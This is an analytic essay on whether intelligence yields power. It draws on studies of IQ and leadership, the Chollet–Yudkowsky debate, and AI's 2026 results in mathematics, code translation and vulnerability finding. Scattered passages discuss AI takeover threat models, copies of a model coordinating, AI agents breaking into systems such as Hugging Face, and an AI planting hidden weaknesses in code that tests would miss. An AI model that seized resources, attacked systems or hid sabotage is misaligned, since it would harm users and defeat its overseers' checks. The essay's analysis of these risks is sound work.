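Friction affects both sides, so it does not automatically protect the weaker one. Watts argues that outcomes depend on the difference in friction between opponents, and that even a small difference can have huge effects. Suppose that on each side something goes wrong after every ten hours of normal operation. A side that needs ten hours to recover is effective half the time, while one that needs an hour is effective 91% of the time. An AI commander that noticed problems and revised its plans faster could therefore gain a great deal even if it prevented no accidents. Intelligence would help much less if recovery meant waiting for fuel or replacement parts.

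Cortés's conquest also depended on his ability to recover from defeat. He lost half his Spanish soldiers in one night and survived because the Tlaxcalans took him in. An AI without such a refuge after a failed first attempt might not get a second.

Many copies of one AI might coordinate better than an army. They could share what each had learned, whereas Clausewitz thought officers could come to understand friction in war only through experience. The conquistadors did not need unity to succeed, since Pizarro's men fought a civil war before they had finished conquering Peru. But identical copies may have the same blind spots, so a deception that fools one could fool them all. Jamming their communications would also leave the copies with different information.

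Copies of a model also need a common goal to cooperate. In three of Payne's games, a model played against a copy of itself, each leading a different country. Neither side ever withdrew, and each game ended with a winner and a loser.

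## Test scores, leaders and stranded explorers: individual minds and human power

If intelligence brings power, the people who run governments and large companies should be among the most intelligent in their countries. Sweden is a good place to check this, because its army tested nearly every young man for decades. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the scores of men born from 1951 to 1980 with their later occupations.

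At about 18, each man took a written test of reasoning that gave him a cognitive score from 1 to 9. Men who scored at least 5 also had an interview with a psychologist, who rated their maturity, persistence, initiative and emotional stability. This produced a separate leadership score. The table gives averages in standard deviations above the mean:

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
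|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 0.58 | 0.65 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.68 | 0.76 | 802 |
| Chief executives (250 or more staff) | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.89 | 0.71 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 1.00 | 0.35 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.21 | 0.71 | 640 |

If test scores follow a normal curve, the average mayor scores higher than about 72% of men, the average large-company chief executive higher than 80% and the average doctor higher than 89%. Barak and Edelman use these figures to argue that AI would be better as an engineer than as a chief executive, and they conclude that societies do not choose their leaders for intellect.

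Intelligence still helps people rise in politics. The average cognitive score increases at each step from unsuccessful council candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Elected politicians also score well above their brothers, and that gap is 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the whole population. Family background therefore explains only part of their advantage.

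In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom had run companies. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, the psychologists' rating and height. But more than 100 times as many managers had a better combination than his and did not get such a job during the seven years of the study.

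By a rough calculation, these figures imply only a weak link between cognitive score and suitability for the job. Suppose large companies choose the one man in 1,000 who is most suitable overall. On a normal curve, these men average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in suitability. If they average only 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in cognitive score, the correlation between cognitive score and suitability is 0.84/3.37, or 0.25. A man three standard deviations above the mean in cognitive score would then have nearly eight times the average chance of getting the job, but that chance would still be less than 1%.

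### Income, wealth and the top of the range

Studies also find only a loose connection between intelligence and money. *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) found that each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year among Americans, after adjusting for other differences between them, but found no clear link between IQ and wealth. The sample was 7,403 people, by then in their mid-40s (Ohio State University, *You don't have to be smart to be rich, study finds*, 2007).

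Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, point out that the link between childhood cognitive ability and wealth may exist but not follow a straight line. They used data from a British study of people born in one week of 1970. Test scores at age 10 had a correlation of 0.21 with household income at 46 and 0.13 with savings. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for about 4% of the variation in income and 2% of that in savings.

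Researchers disagree about what happens among the highest earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) examined 59,000 Swedish men. Their average cognitive ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige among top occupations, such as doctor, judge and member of parliament, were also unrelated to ability.

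Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö found the opposite in Finland and Norway, using records of more than 350,000 men in each country. They report that ability rises most steeply among the very highest earners, and that men with the lowest scores were almost absent from that group (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution: *IQ matters more at the very top*, 2024). In an early draft on the Finnish data, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), Terviö could not explain the difference from Sweden.

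The Swedish plateau does not show that extra intelligence stops raising earnings, because it describes how intelligent top earners are, while a forecast about AI depends on what more intelligent people earn. If the largest incomes depend heavily on luck or family connections, top earners can have fairly ordinary scores even though each gain in ability raises expected pay. Terviö also compared average earnings at different levels of ability and found that they rose throughout the range, more steeply near the top. He cites a related finding that about 7% of Finnish men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test had filed patents, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

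### Authority, trust and clever nations

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that power mostly comes from the authority and trust needed to get many people to cooperate. In his view, Donald Trump is powerful because the US government gives him a great deal of authority and hundreds of millions of people regard that government as legitimate, not because he can out-think everyone else. Patel suggests that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning.

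Patel also guesses that extreme power may be less closely related to abstract reasoning than to height. In Swedish companies, however, Adams and colleagues found that cognitive ability predicted who became chief executive better than height did. But the psychologists' rating was the best predictor, which supports Patel's broader argument.

This is hard to apply to AI because IQ tests measure only part of what *intelligence* means here. Predicting how people will react and planning how to win their trust are also cognitive skills, and a superintelligence would by definition exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive skills. A reader replying to Patel makes this point, arguing that one AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people. The AI would still have to get people to grant it authority, and people may be willing to grant authority to a leader partly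 because the leader is human.

Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ is only modestly related to a person's income, but a country's average IQ is strongly related to its prosperity. The explanation is that a person's intelligence also benefits other people. More intelligent societies save more, cooperate more and can organise difficult work such as making semiconductors.

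Critics of this research question its data. The best-known table of national IQs, which Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002, relied on small or unrepresentative samples for many countries and estimated others from neighbouring countries' scores. Critics also point out that prosperity can raise test scores through better schooling and health. Average scores can change quickly. Terviö reports that the average among Finnish conscripts rose from 5.05 for men born in 1962 to 5.87 for men born in the mid-1970s, a gain equivalent to about six IQ points and far too fast for genetic change to explain.

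Averages would also give a stronger correlation even if intelligence had no benefits for other people, because the good and bad luck that can decide one person's income largely cancels out across a population. Jones's mechanism is plausible, but comparing the two correlations is not enough to establish it.

### Ten standard deviations up

The main objection to drawing conclusions about AI from any of these studies is that humans differ very little from one another. Yudkowsky makes this case in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, and it did not run 10,000 times faster. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine and slightly different ornaments.

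His reasoning comes from genetics. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, and that person's children would usually not inherit all ten. Natural selection therefore cannot easily build a complex ability unless nearly everyone already has most of its parts. If so, people differ mainly in how the same mental machinery is adjusted, and an AI could differ from all of them in ways that they do not differ from each other.

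Zagorsky's income figures show how much depends on what happens outside the human range. The middle of his estimate is $425 per IQ point. A standard deviation is 15 points, so it is worth $6,375 a year. Suppose this holds up to two standard deviations above the mean, which includes about 98% of people. The forecast for an agent at ten standard deviations then depends entirely on the shape of the line beyond that point:

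| Value of each standard deviation above the second | Extra yearly income at ten |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $12,750 |
| The same as before | $63,750 |
| Twice the one before it | $3.3 million |
| Ten times the one before it | $708 billion |

A sample the size of Zagorsky's would contain about 170 people who score more than two standard deviations above the mean, and only about ten of them would score more than three above. At three standard deviations, the predictions in the first three rows are $12,750, $19,125 and $25,500. With about ten people, ordinary variation in income would hide differences that small. Even the much larger Scandinavian studies differ on whether the line flattens or steepens, and they cover only the range of human intelligence.

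Extending the line for Swedish chief executives would give an agent ten standard deviations above the mean a 27% chance of running a large company. That is an odd prediction for something that far exceeds every human at nearly every mental task, which suggests that the line would not stay straight. But the human data cannot show whether it would bend up or down.

"Ten standard deviations" is not well defined. IQ tests rank people and then fit the ranks to a normal curve, on which fewer than one person in 10²³ would score ten standard deviations above the mean. The Swedish scale gives the top 4% of men the same score. Any forecast for an AI needs a different measure, such as the length of the tasks it can complete or the amount of evidence it needs to learn something.

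### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

In a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet cited the ordinary lives of very intelligent people in arguing that intelligence depends on the body, upbringing and culture around it, and that these are now the bottleneck. He wrote that a smart person who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape", and that an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a clever person does today. In 2026 he made a different claim, that intelligence itself has an upper bound.

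Chollet began with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He took this to mean that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought citing it was a bad sign.

Yudkowsky explains why with a coin. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, a thousand heads in a row reveal nothing about the next toss. The theorem averages over worlds that are mostly like this. A more useful rule, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, starts from the assumption that the coin may have any fixed bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

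(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After a thousand heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%, that the next flip will be heads. The rule can estimate the bias of any coin, but it cannot detect that heads and tails are alternating. A person would notice, and so can learn in a wider range of situations. Since the real world is full of regularities, one mind can be more general than another in a way that matters.

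That answers the argument from the theorem, but Chollet's claim about surroundings does not depend on it. He noted that children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language. Yudkowsky accepts that every learner needs some experience but replies that it does not follow that every learner needs a lot. Human players took centuries to develop the art of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and surpassed them in three days by playing against itself.

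The online essay *Limits to Learning* argues that Go is a special case, because self-play gave AlphaGo Zero as many games as it could use. The essay predicts that an AI attempting something unprecedented, such as a takeover, would first fail conspicuously, because only failure would supply the data it needed. An AI could make some of its mistakes in private, but the need to learn from failure is still a good reason to doubt that general ability will grow as fast as AlphaGo Zero's skill at Go.

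### Explorers who starved among well-fed neighbours

*The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, contains the best-known evidence for Chollet's side. It describes European explorers who died in places where local people lived well.

In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed to the Canadian Arctic with two strong ships and about three years' food. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died. Inuit families had lived in the region for centuries by hunting seals, building snow houses and sewing clothes from animal skins. Franklin's men had months to work out how to do the same, and their lives depended on it.

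Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people used for flour, but they seem to have skipped steps in preparing it. Nardoo contains a substance that destroys vitamin B1, and both men wasted away while eating plenty of the fern. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Nobody in 1861 could have reasoned their way to the danger, because scientists had not yet discovered vitamins. The Yandruwandha did not know about vitamins either, but their method had presumably developed over generations, as people copied those who stayed healthy. Henrich argues that much of what looks like human cleverness comes from this kind of accumulation, and that individuals who lose access to it are surprisingly helpless.

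Franklin's case is an imperfect test of intelligence against culture, because his party was far larger than the groups in which Inuit hunted, and the area may not have had enough game to feed it. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen did much better on the same island. He spent two winters there from 1903 with a crew of six, learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and later used fur clothing and dog sledges to reach the South Pole. An outsider willing to learn from the Inuit could therefore pick up in two years what had taken much longer to invent.

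An AI trained on humanity's writing starts much closer to Amundsen's position than to Franklin's, because it has read about seal hunting, nardoo and vitamin B1. It is in Franklin's position only when the knowledge it needs is unwritten, as much laboratory and factory skill is, or when nobody has that knowledge yet.

### Why chimpanzees don't build rockets

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence that intelligence brings power is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. He argues that the limited success of the cleverest humans doesn't show that intelligence has limits, any more than the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets proves that no human can walk on the Moon.

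There are three ways to explain the gap. Human brains, about three times as large, may be better at solving problems. Humans may instead owe their success to culture, with little difference between individual minds. Or human brains may be special mainly because they can absorb and pass on culture.

*Limits to Learning* takes the second view, putting the difference in individual intelligence at "small to none". Barak and Edelman are more cautious, but think humans' greater ability to pass on knowledge arguably matters more than the gap between individuals. They note that the world economy has grown about 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution while brains have stayed the same. They think Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later, not because he was smarter.

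Experiments favour the third explanation. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning from a demonstration. Adult humans may still be better than chimpanzees at solving problems, since children's brains are still developing. Other psychologists raised chimpanzees in human homes and taught some of them signs or symbols. The apes learned a few hundred at most and never came close to a human education. Culture did little for them because their brains could not absorb it, and human brains also achieve little without culture.

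*Limits to Learning* itself lists larger brains among humans' adaptations to culture and notes that larger artificial networks learn more from the same data. Both points are hard to reconcile with a near-zero difference in intelligence.

A simple model shows how a modest difference between individuals could produce an enormous one between species. Suppose each generation successfully copies a fraction *r* of what the last one knew and adds *a* new discoveries. Knowledge then grows until the losses equal the additions, at

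*a* / (1 − *r*).

A species that makes ten discoveries per generation and copies 90% of its knowledge to the next will level off at 100 discoveries. One that copies 99% will reach 1,000, and one that copies 99.9% will reach 10,000. The last species ends up with more knowledge because it loses less, and its members need not be much better at inventing anything.

This weakens the analogy between chimpanzees facing humans and humans facing AI. Humanity's lead came from a small improvement in minds whose effects took thousands of generations to build up, and a lone human among chimpanzees would not have had it. But the model also shows why someone who compared only how well individuals solve problems could badly underestimate the eventual gap. People could make the same mistake about AI if it accumulates knowledge better than they do.

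### One mind or a society?

An AI system with many copies is hard to place on either side of the comparison. A person with an exceptional IQ is still one person, who must sleep, earn a living and persuade others to help. Many AI copies can do the work of a workforce, and each starts with much of what humanity has written down. In the model above, copying a file is the case where *r* equals one, so no knowledge is lost and the total can keep growing, although mistakes would also be copied in full.

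Copies may also communicate better than people. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum and had advice from four strong players. Yudkowsky thinks this shows how inefficiently human minds combine, because speech is slow and carries little information. But it was only one game, and Kasparov could read his opponents' ideas because the forum was public. AI copies can exchange data much faster than people, but a million of them might still suffer the confusion of a large organisation.

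A society has variety that copies lack. According to *Limits to Learning*, culture advances when many people try different things and the next generation imitates the few that succeed. Copies of one model tend to try the same things and make the same mistakes. If *N* advisers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is *c*, averaging their estimates is worth as much as averaging

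*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*c*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a million copies are worth about two independent advisers. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about ten. Giving the copies different training or information would help by lowering the correlation.

The formula applies to pooling opinions on one question. A million copies that each read a different report or write a different part of a program can still do nearly a million times as much work as one. An AI workforce would therefore be much more like a society in how much work it does than in the range of its ideas.

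Copies of an AI do not automatically have a society's authority. Patel expects AI to gain influence through automated firms that outcompete human ones in the ordinary way, rather than through one AI that out-thinks everybody. He presents this as a better picture than a lone scheming AI, but it is not necessarily safer. If people let AI systems run successful companies, those systems would gain control of money, staff and equipment through the same institutions that give human leaders their power.

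## Superhuman AI in mathematics and software: what it has changed outside its domain

AI systems already surpass people in several domains, so there is a record of what such skill does to the world outside. It might give power to the system itself or to the people who own it. So far the owners have gained far more. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, describes Anthropic's stock-market listing as the biggest in history. The effects of the skills themselves have been uneven:

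| Domain | Lead over humans | Effect outside the domain | What limited the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Programs win almost every even game | Very little | The programs can only choose moves |
| Protein shapes | AlphaFold predicted 200 million; laboratories had worked out about 170,000 | Some laboratory work became unnecessary | New drugs still need human trials |
| Mathematics | AI solved problems that had defeated people for up to 167 years | Little yet, except in cryptography | Few practical tasks depend on the answers |
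| Rewriting programs | Days or months instead of a year or more | Companies can afford changes they used to rule out | The method needs a working program and thorough tests |
| Finding security flaws | Recorded flaws doubled in a year, mostly because of AI | More repairs to make, and more flaws for attackers to use | People still have to confirm, fix and install |

### Two prize problems in three months

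On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems worth $1 million each. Mathematicians had previously solved only one of them, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether they can break down. The climate scientist Tapio Schneider (2026) explains in *Headlines and inside stories* that they can. If a smooth outside force stirs a fluid in the right way, the equations give it an infinite speed after a finite time, although its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents explored different approaches in parallel, and the proof passed a check in Lean.

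The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the function

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis states, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½. This limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their average spacing.

AI went from failure to success on the Riemann hypothesis within months. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros obey it, up from 41.6%. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker version by October. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a full proof, found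 with Claude. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, which needs no outside force.

Few people expected an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. But Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof without AI, and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. They are still checking it. If it is correct, the best human was only slightly behind AI, even though people had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years.

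### Why so little followed in practice

Engineers expect the Navier–Stokes result to change little. Justin Beroz, who runs a company specialising in turbulence, summed up its effect as "not much" in an interview for Kovac's *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*. The equations only approximate a real fluid. Schneider points out that they stop applying once the energy concentrates at very small scales, so nothing in a real fluid becomes infinite. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that such a result would not radically change weather or climate modelling.

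The Riemann hypothesis has had even less effect on cryptography, where many people expected one because RSA encryption uses large primes. Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) says the consequences are "nothing at all". To make a key, a computer picks large numbers at random until it finds primes. Mathematicians proved in 1896 that about one number in ln *x* is prime near a number *x*. For a prime of 1,024 bits, that is one in 710, so a computer that tries only odd numbers needs about 355 attempts on average. The Riemann hypothesis guarantees that the estimated number of primes up to that size is accurate to better than one part in 10¹⁴⁹, but this extra precision does not help in making keys.

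Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone with a practical use for it could have acted on it without a proof. The proof mainly benefits other mathematicians. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that it confirms hundreds of theorems that began "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Yates compares the proof to learning the structure of the atom before anyone had nuclear power. The comparison is a fair warning against judging a result after two weeks, though most theorems never have a comparable use.

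Using the ideas in the proof also requires understanding them. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, which several programs had checked by the next day. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and Romero quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede complain in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof nobody understands brings no insight. But experts did unpack October's proof of the weaker version, and one called its implications "staggering". The work has therefore shifted from proving theorems to understanding the proofs, and AI may get better at that too.

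Mathematical skill had a much quicker effect in cryptography. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December affect systems in everyday use, which were exposed because their security depended on nobody being able to solve certain problems. The power a mathematical discovery brings depends largely on what people have built on the assumption that nobody would make it.

Engineering could be another route, if AI improves simulation software. Beroz estimates that a new aircraft can take ten years and $30 billion to develop, and that roughly half of both goes on physical prototypes and wind-tunnel tests because the software is not good enough to replace them. Perfect simulation would therefore save up to five years and $15 billion. Schneider expects trust to be an obstacle. People can rely on an AI weather forecast without understanding it because they can check it the next day,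 but they can flight-test an aircraft only after building it. Until then, engineers need reasoning they can test step by step.

### A year's programming in 11 days

Software can be checked quickly, unlike aircraft designs. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. GitHub did something similar with the software that runs its Copilot coding agent.

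| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig before the change | More than 800,000 lines of Rust after it |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of the AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Developers' estimate without AI | A small team for a year | A whole team for one or two years |

The Bun figures come from *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), except for the cost, which Willison (2026) gives at the prices an outside customer would pay. For GitHub, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) gives the size and time, and *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) gives the cost. The estimate comes from GitHub's Stephen Toub, quoted in *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026). Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot, so both companies have a reason to make the savings look large.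 But even if a human team could have done the work in half the estimated time, Bun's rewrite would have been about 16 times faster.

Sumner had Claude first write rules for converting one language into the other. Then, for each file, one copy of Claude wrote the new version and two others, which saw only the result, looked for reasons it was wrong. At its peak, this process produced 1,300 lines a minute. About two minutes into the full run, copies working in the same folder began to interfere with one another's unfinished changes, a problem familiar from human organisations. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the copies into four groups of 16.

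The project depended on a set of tests that people had already built, containing a million checks. Because the tests were written in a third language, they worked equally well on the old program and the new one. An AI writing a program for a new purpose would have no such tests, and somebody would have to decide what the program should do.

GitHub took nine times as long, partly because it chose a more cautious approach. It replaced the old program in 128 instalments, with human review, while continuing to release new versions. In both cases the realistic alternative was no rewrite at all, rather than a slower one. Sumner had ruled out a year without improvements for users, and Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before AI agents.

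Anthropic's coding tool has run on the translated version of Bun since June. It starts 10% faster on Linux, and Sumner writes that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". A good translation should go unnoticed, but this one also shows that a huge amount of skilled work can change little about what people experience.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

AI has had more visible effects on computer security. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded software flaws for the year by 13 November 2026. Another count gives 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI. Anthropic's programme, Glasswing, accounts for only about 0.5% of the 2026 total, so the ability to find flaws with AI is already widespread.

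Attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws. That share has stayed steady while the total has doubled, so twice as many flaws are exploited, roughly 1,400 instead of 670. Google's much narrower count also shows an increase. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is a 67% higher monthly rate.

Far fewer flaws have been fixed than found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, describes VulnCheck's review of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

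Finding flaws in software used to be the slow part of fixing them, because it took scarce experts a long time to read the code. AI can now read code in bulk, but a maintainer, often a volunteer, still has to confirm that each reported flaw is real, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else. Then everyone who uses the software has to install the new version. Suppose maintainers can deal with 5,000 flaws a month. If discoveries rise from 5,000 to 10,000 a month, the backlog grows by 60,000 in a year, and finding flaws even faster only adds to it.

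Better judgement could relieve this bottleneck. If only 1.4% of flaws will ever be exploited, a defender who could narrow 100,000 flaws to the 5,000 most dangerous would have 95% fewer to fix urgently. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends prioritizing flaws by evidence of attacks, how exposed a system is and how serious its failure would be, rather than by severity scores alone. AI can also write patches, but it can't make organizations such as hospitals install them.

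In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. By the end of September, that gap looked less likely to last. Google's researchers told Greig that attackers were getting better at using AI to study published patches, work out the original flaws and attack systems that had not yet installed the patches, so a patch can increase the danger to anyone who is slow to install it.

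AI agents can themselves also attack computer systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). In a test the same month, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Both incidents show that an AI skilled with computers can affect the world without first having to persuade anyone or build anything.

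### Fukuyama's water pipes

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that economic growth is held back by the difficulty of building real objects and getting people to agree to change, not by a lack of intelligence. Building takes materials, energy and many rounds of trial and error. Engineers know what a good city water system looks like, but in many poor countries residents don't want to pay for one, workers fear for their jobs and armed gangs profit from water shortages. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligence might understand these obstacles but would have "no way of overcoming" them.

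That last claim goes too far. Finding a deal that compensates the workers, or a way to build support for higher charges, depends partly on intelligence, and some cities have managed it. But Fukuyama is right that a better design for the pipes would not help much. He also argues that the success of internet companies has misled people about AI, because software spreads without new factories. The Bun rewrite is an example, since Sumner needed no new equipment or building permits.

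Economic statistics in 2026 gave Fukuyama some support. Noah Smith observed in the Noahpinion essay that productivity growth was decent but "nothing really amazing", and that employment had not changed much, although AI was by then disproving long-standing mathematical conjectures. He quoted two explanations. Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other frictions. The investor Clifford Sosin argues that mathematics and coding are unusually easy for AI because answers can be checked and the gaps between known facts are easy to fill, whereas in other fields better reasoning "doesn't produce new facts".

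Amdahl's law suggests a third explanation. If programming makes up 2% of an economy's costs, making it free would save only 2%, unless cheap software changed how other industries worked. Such changes take time. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. Ordinary economic figures in mid-2026 are therefore good evidence against an immediate economic explosion but weak evidence about the next decade.

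They are even weaker as evidence about power. A break-in can give an intruder a great deal of access without adding anything to productivity. Fukuyama's obstacles protect a city's old water system because residents can refuse to cooperate with a new one, but an agent that wanted to disrupt the old one would not need their agreement.

### What chess programs can't show

Sceptics sometimes argue that the world has lived safely with superhuman AI for decades, since a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 and no chess program has gained any power since. The usual reply is that these systems were narrow. A chess program has no goals beyond the game and no means of acting outside it, so even a much stronger one would not seize money or other resources. Its record is little guide to how a general agent would behave if it could pursue many goals and use the internet. By the same reasoning,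 victories at chess and Go are poor evidence that a general agent would win contests in the wider world.

The models of 2026 are a better test, because the same kind of system can write proofs, translate programs and operate computers. Williams reports that Yudkowsky considers the Riemann proof the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", but also raises the possibility that such skill does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that models could solve the hardest problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

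Other tests already suggest that the divide is less sharp. AI systems have roughly matched the best human forecasters and persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters. But their lead in these areas is smaller than in mathematics and software, and speed explains most of their advantage in persuasion. This fits Sosin's point about checking, since Lean can check a model's proof within seconds, while checking a forecast may take months.

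The other half of the reply concerns access, which people are now giving to AI. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month. To read its million new lines in 11 days, a person would have had to read about 63 lines a minute, day and night, so Sumner relied on tests and other copies of Claude to check the code. Nothing suggests that Claude hid anything in it, but tests designed to catch accidental errors might miss a weakness that an AI planted on purpose.

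## Proposed measurements of the returns to intelligence

AI systems differ from people in speed, training, tools and access as well as in intelligence, so their record in a field cannot show how much intelligence alone contributed to the results. A direct measurement would vary intelligence, hold other resources fixed and record a real outcome instead of a test score.

Measurements might not end the dispute. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether human-level AI would transform society differ mostly in their philosophical views of technological change, rather than in their views of the technology itself. If so, the two sides might expect the same result from every experiment that anyone can run soon. The two sides could check this by writing down their predictions beforehand.

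### Changing the model and nothing else

Suppose a laboratory is searching for catalysts, substances that speed up a chemical reaction. Four AI models of increasing ability each direct its work for a year, with the same staff, equipment and budget. The budget includes the cost of running the models, because a weaker model that costs a tenth as much could run ten times as many copies. The outcome is the number of new catalysts that a second laboratory confirms. The owners then repeat the trial with enough money for twice as many experiments. These invented results show what three explanations would predict:

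| Explanation | Catalysts found by models 1 to 4 | With twice as many experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (only eight catalysts exist) | 4, 7, 8, 8 | 6, 8, 8, 8 |
| Bottleneck (too few experiments) | 4, 7, 8, 8 | 4, 8, 14, 16 |
| Steady returns | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 3, 6, 12, 24 |

With the normal budget, a ceiling and a bottleneck produce the same flat curve. Only the extra experiments distinguish them.

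Anyone who shares Chollet's view that people with good tools are already near the bound on intelligence should expect the curve to flatten at about the level of a good human director, however many experiments the laboratory can run. If bottlenecks are the main limit, doubling the number of experiments should help more than switching to a better model. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects strict "speed limits" on AI progress, and people who agree with it should predict that each new model will need fewer experiments per catalyst than the last.

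Researchers also need to choose a scale of ability in advance. Genewein and colleagues describe "benchmark stitching", a statistical method that puts the results of many different tests on one scale. But the size of the units on such a scale is partly a choice, and stretching part of the scale can turn a straight line into a curve. A plateau stays flat whatever the units, so the test can identify one more reliably than it can show whether returns are steady, falling or rising.

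A plateau in performance can be misleading if researchers use a model badly. When the chess program Leela played without its queen, extra computation stopped improving its play with ordinary search, but the same extra computation helped greatly once the program had a realistic model of its opponent.

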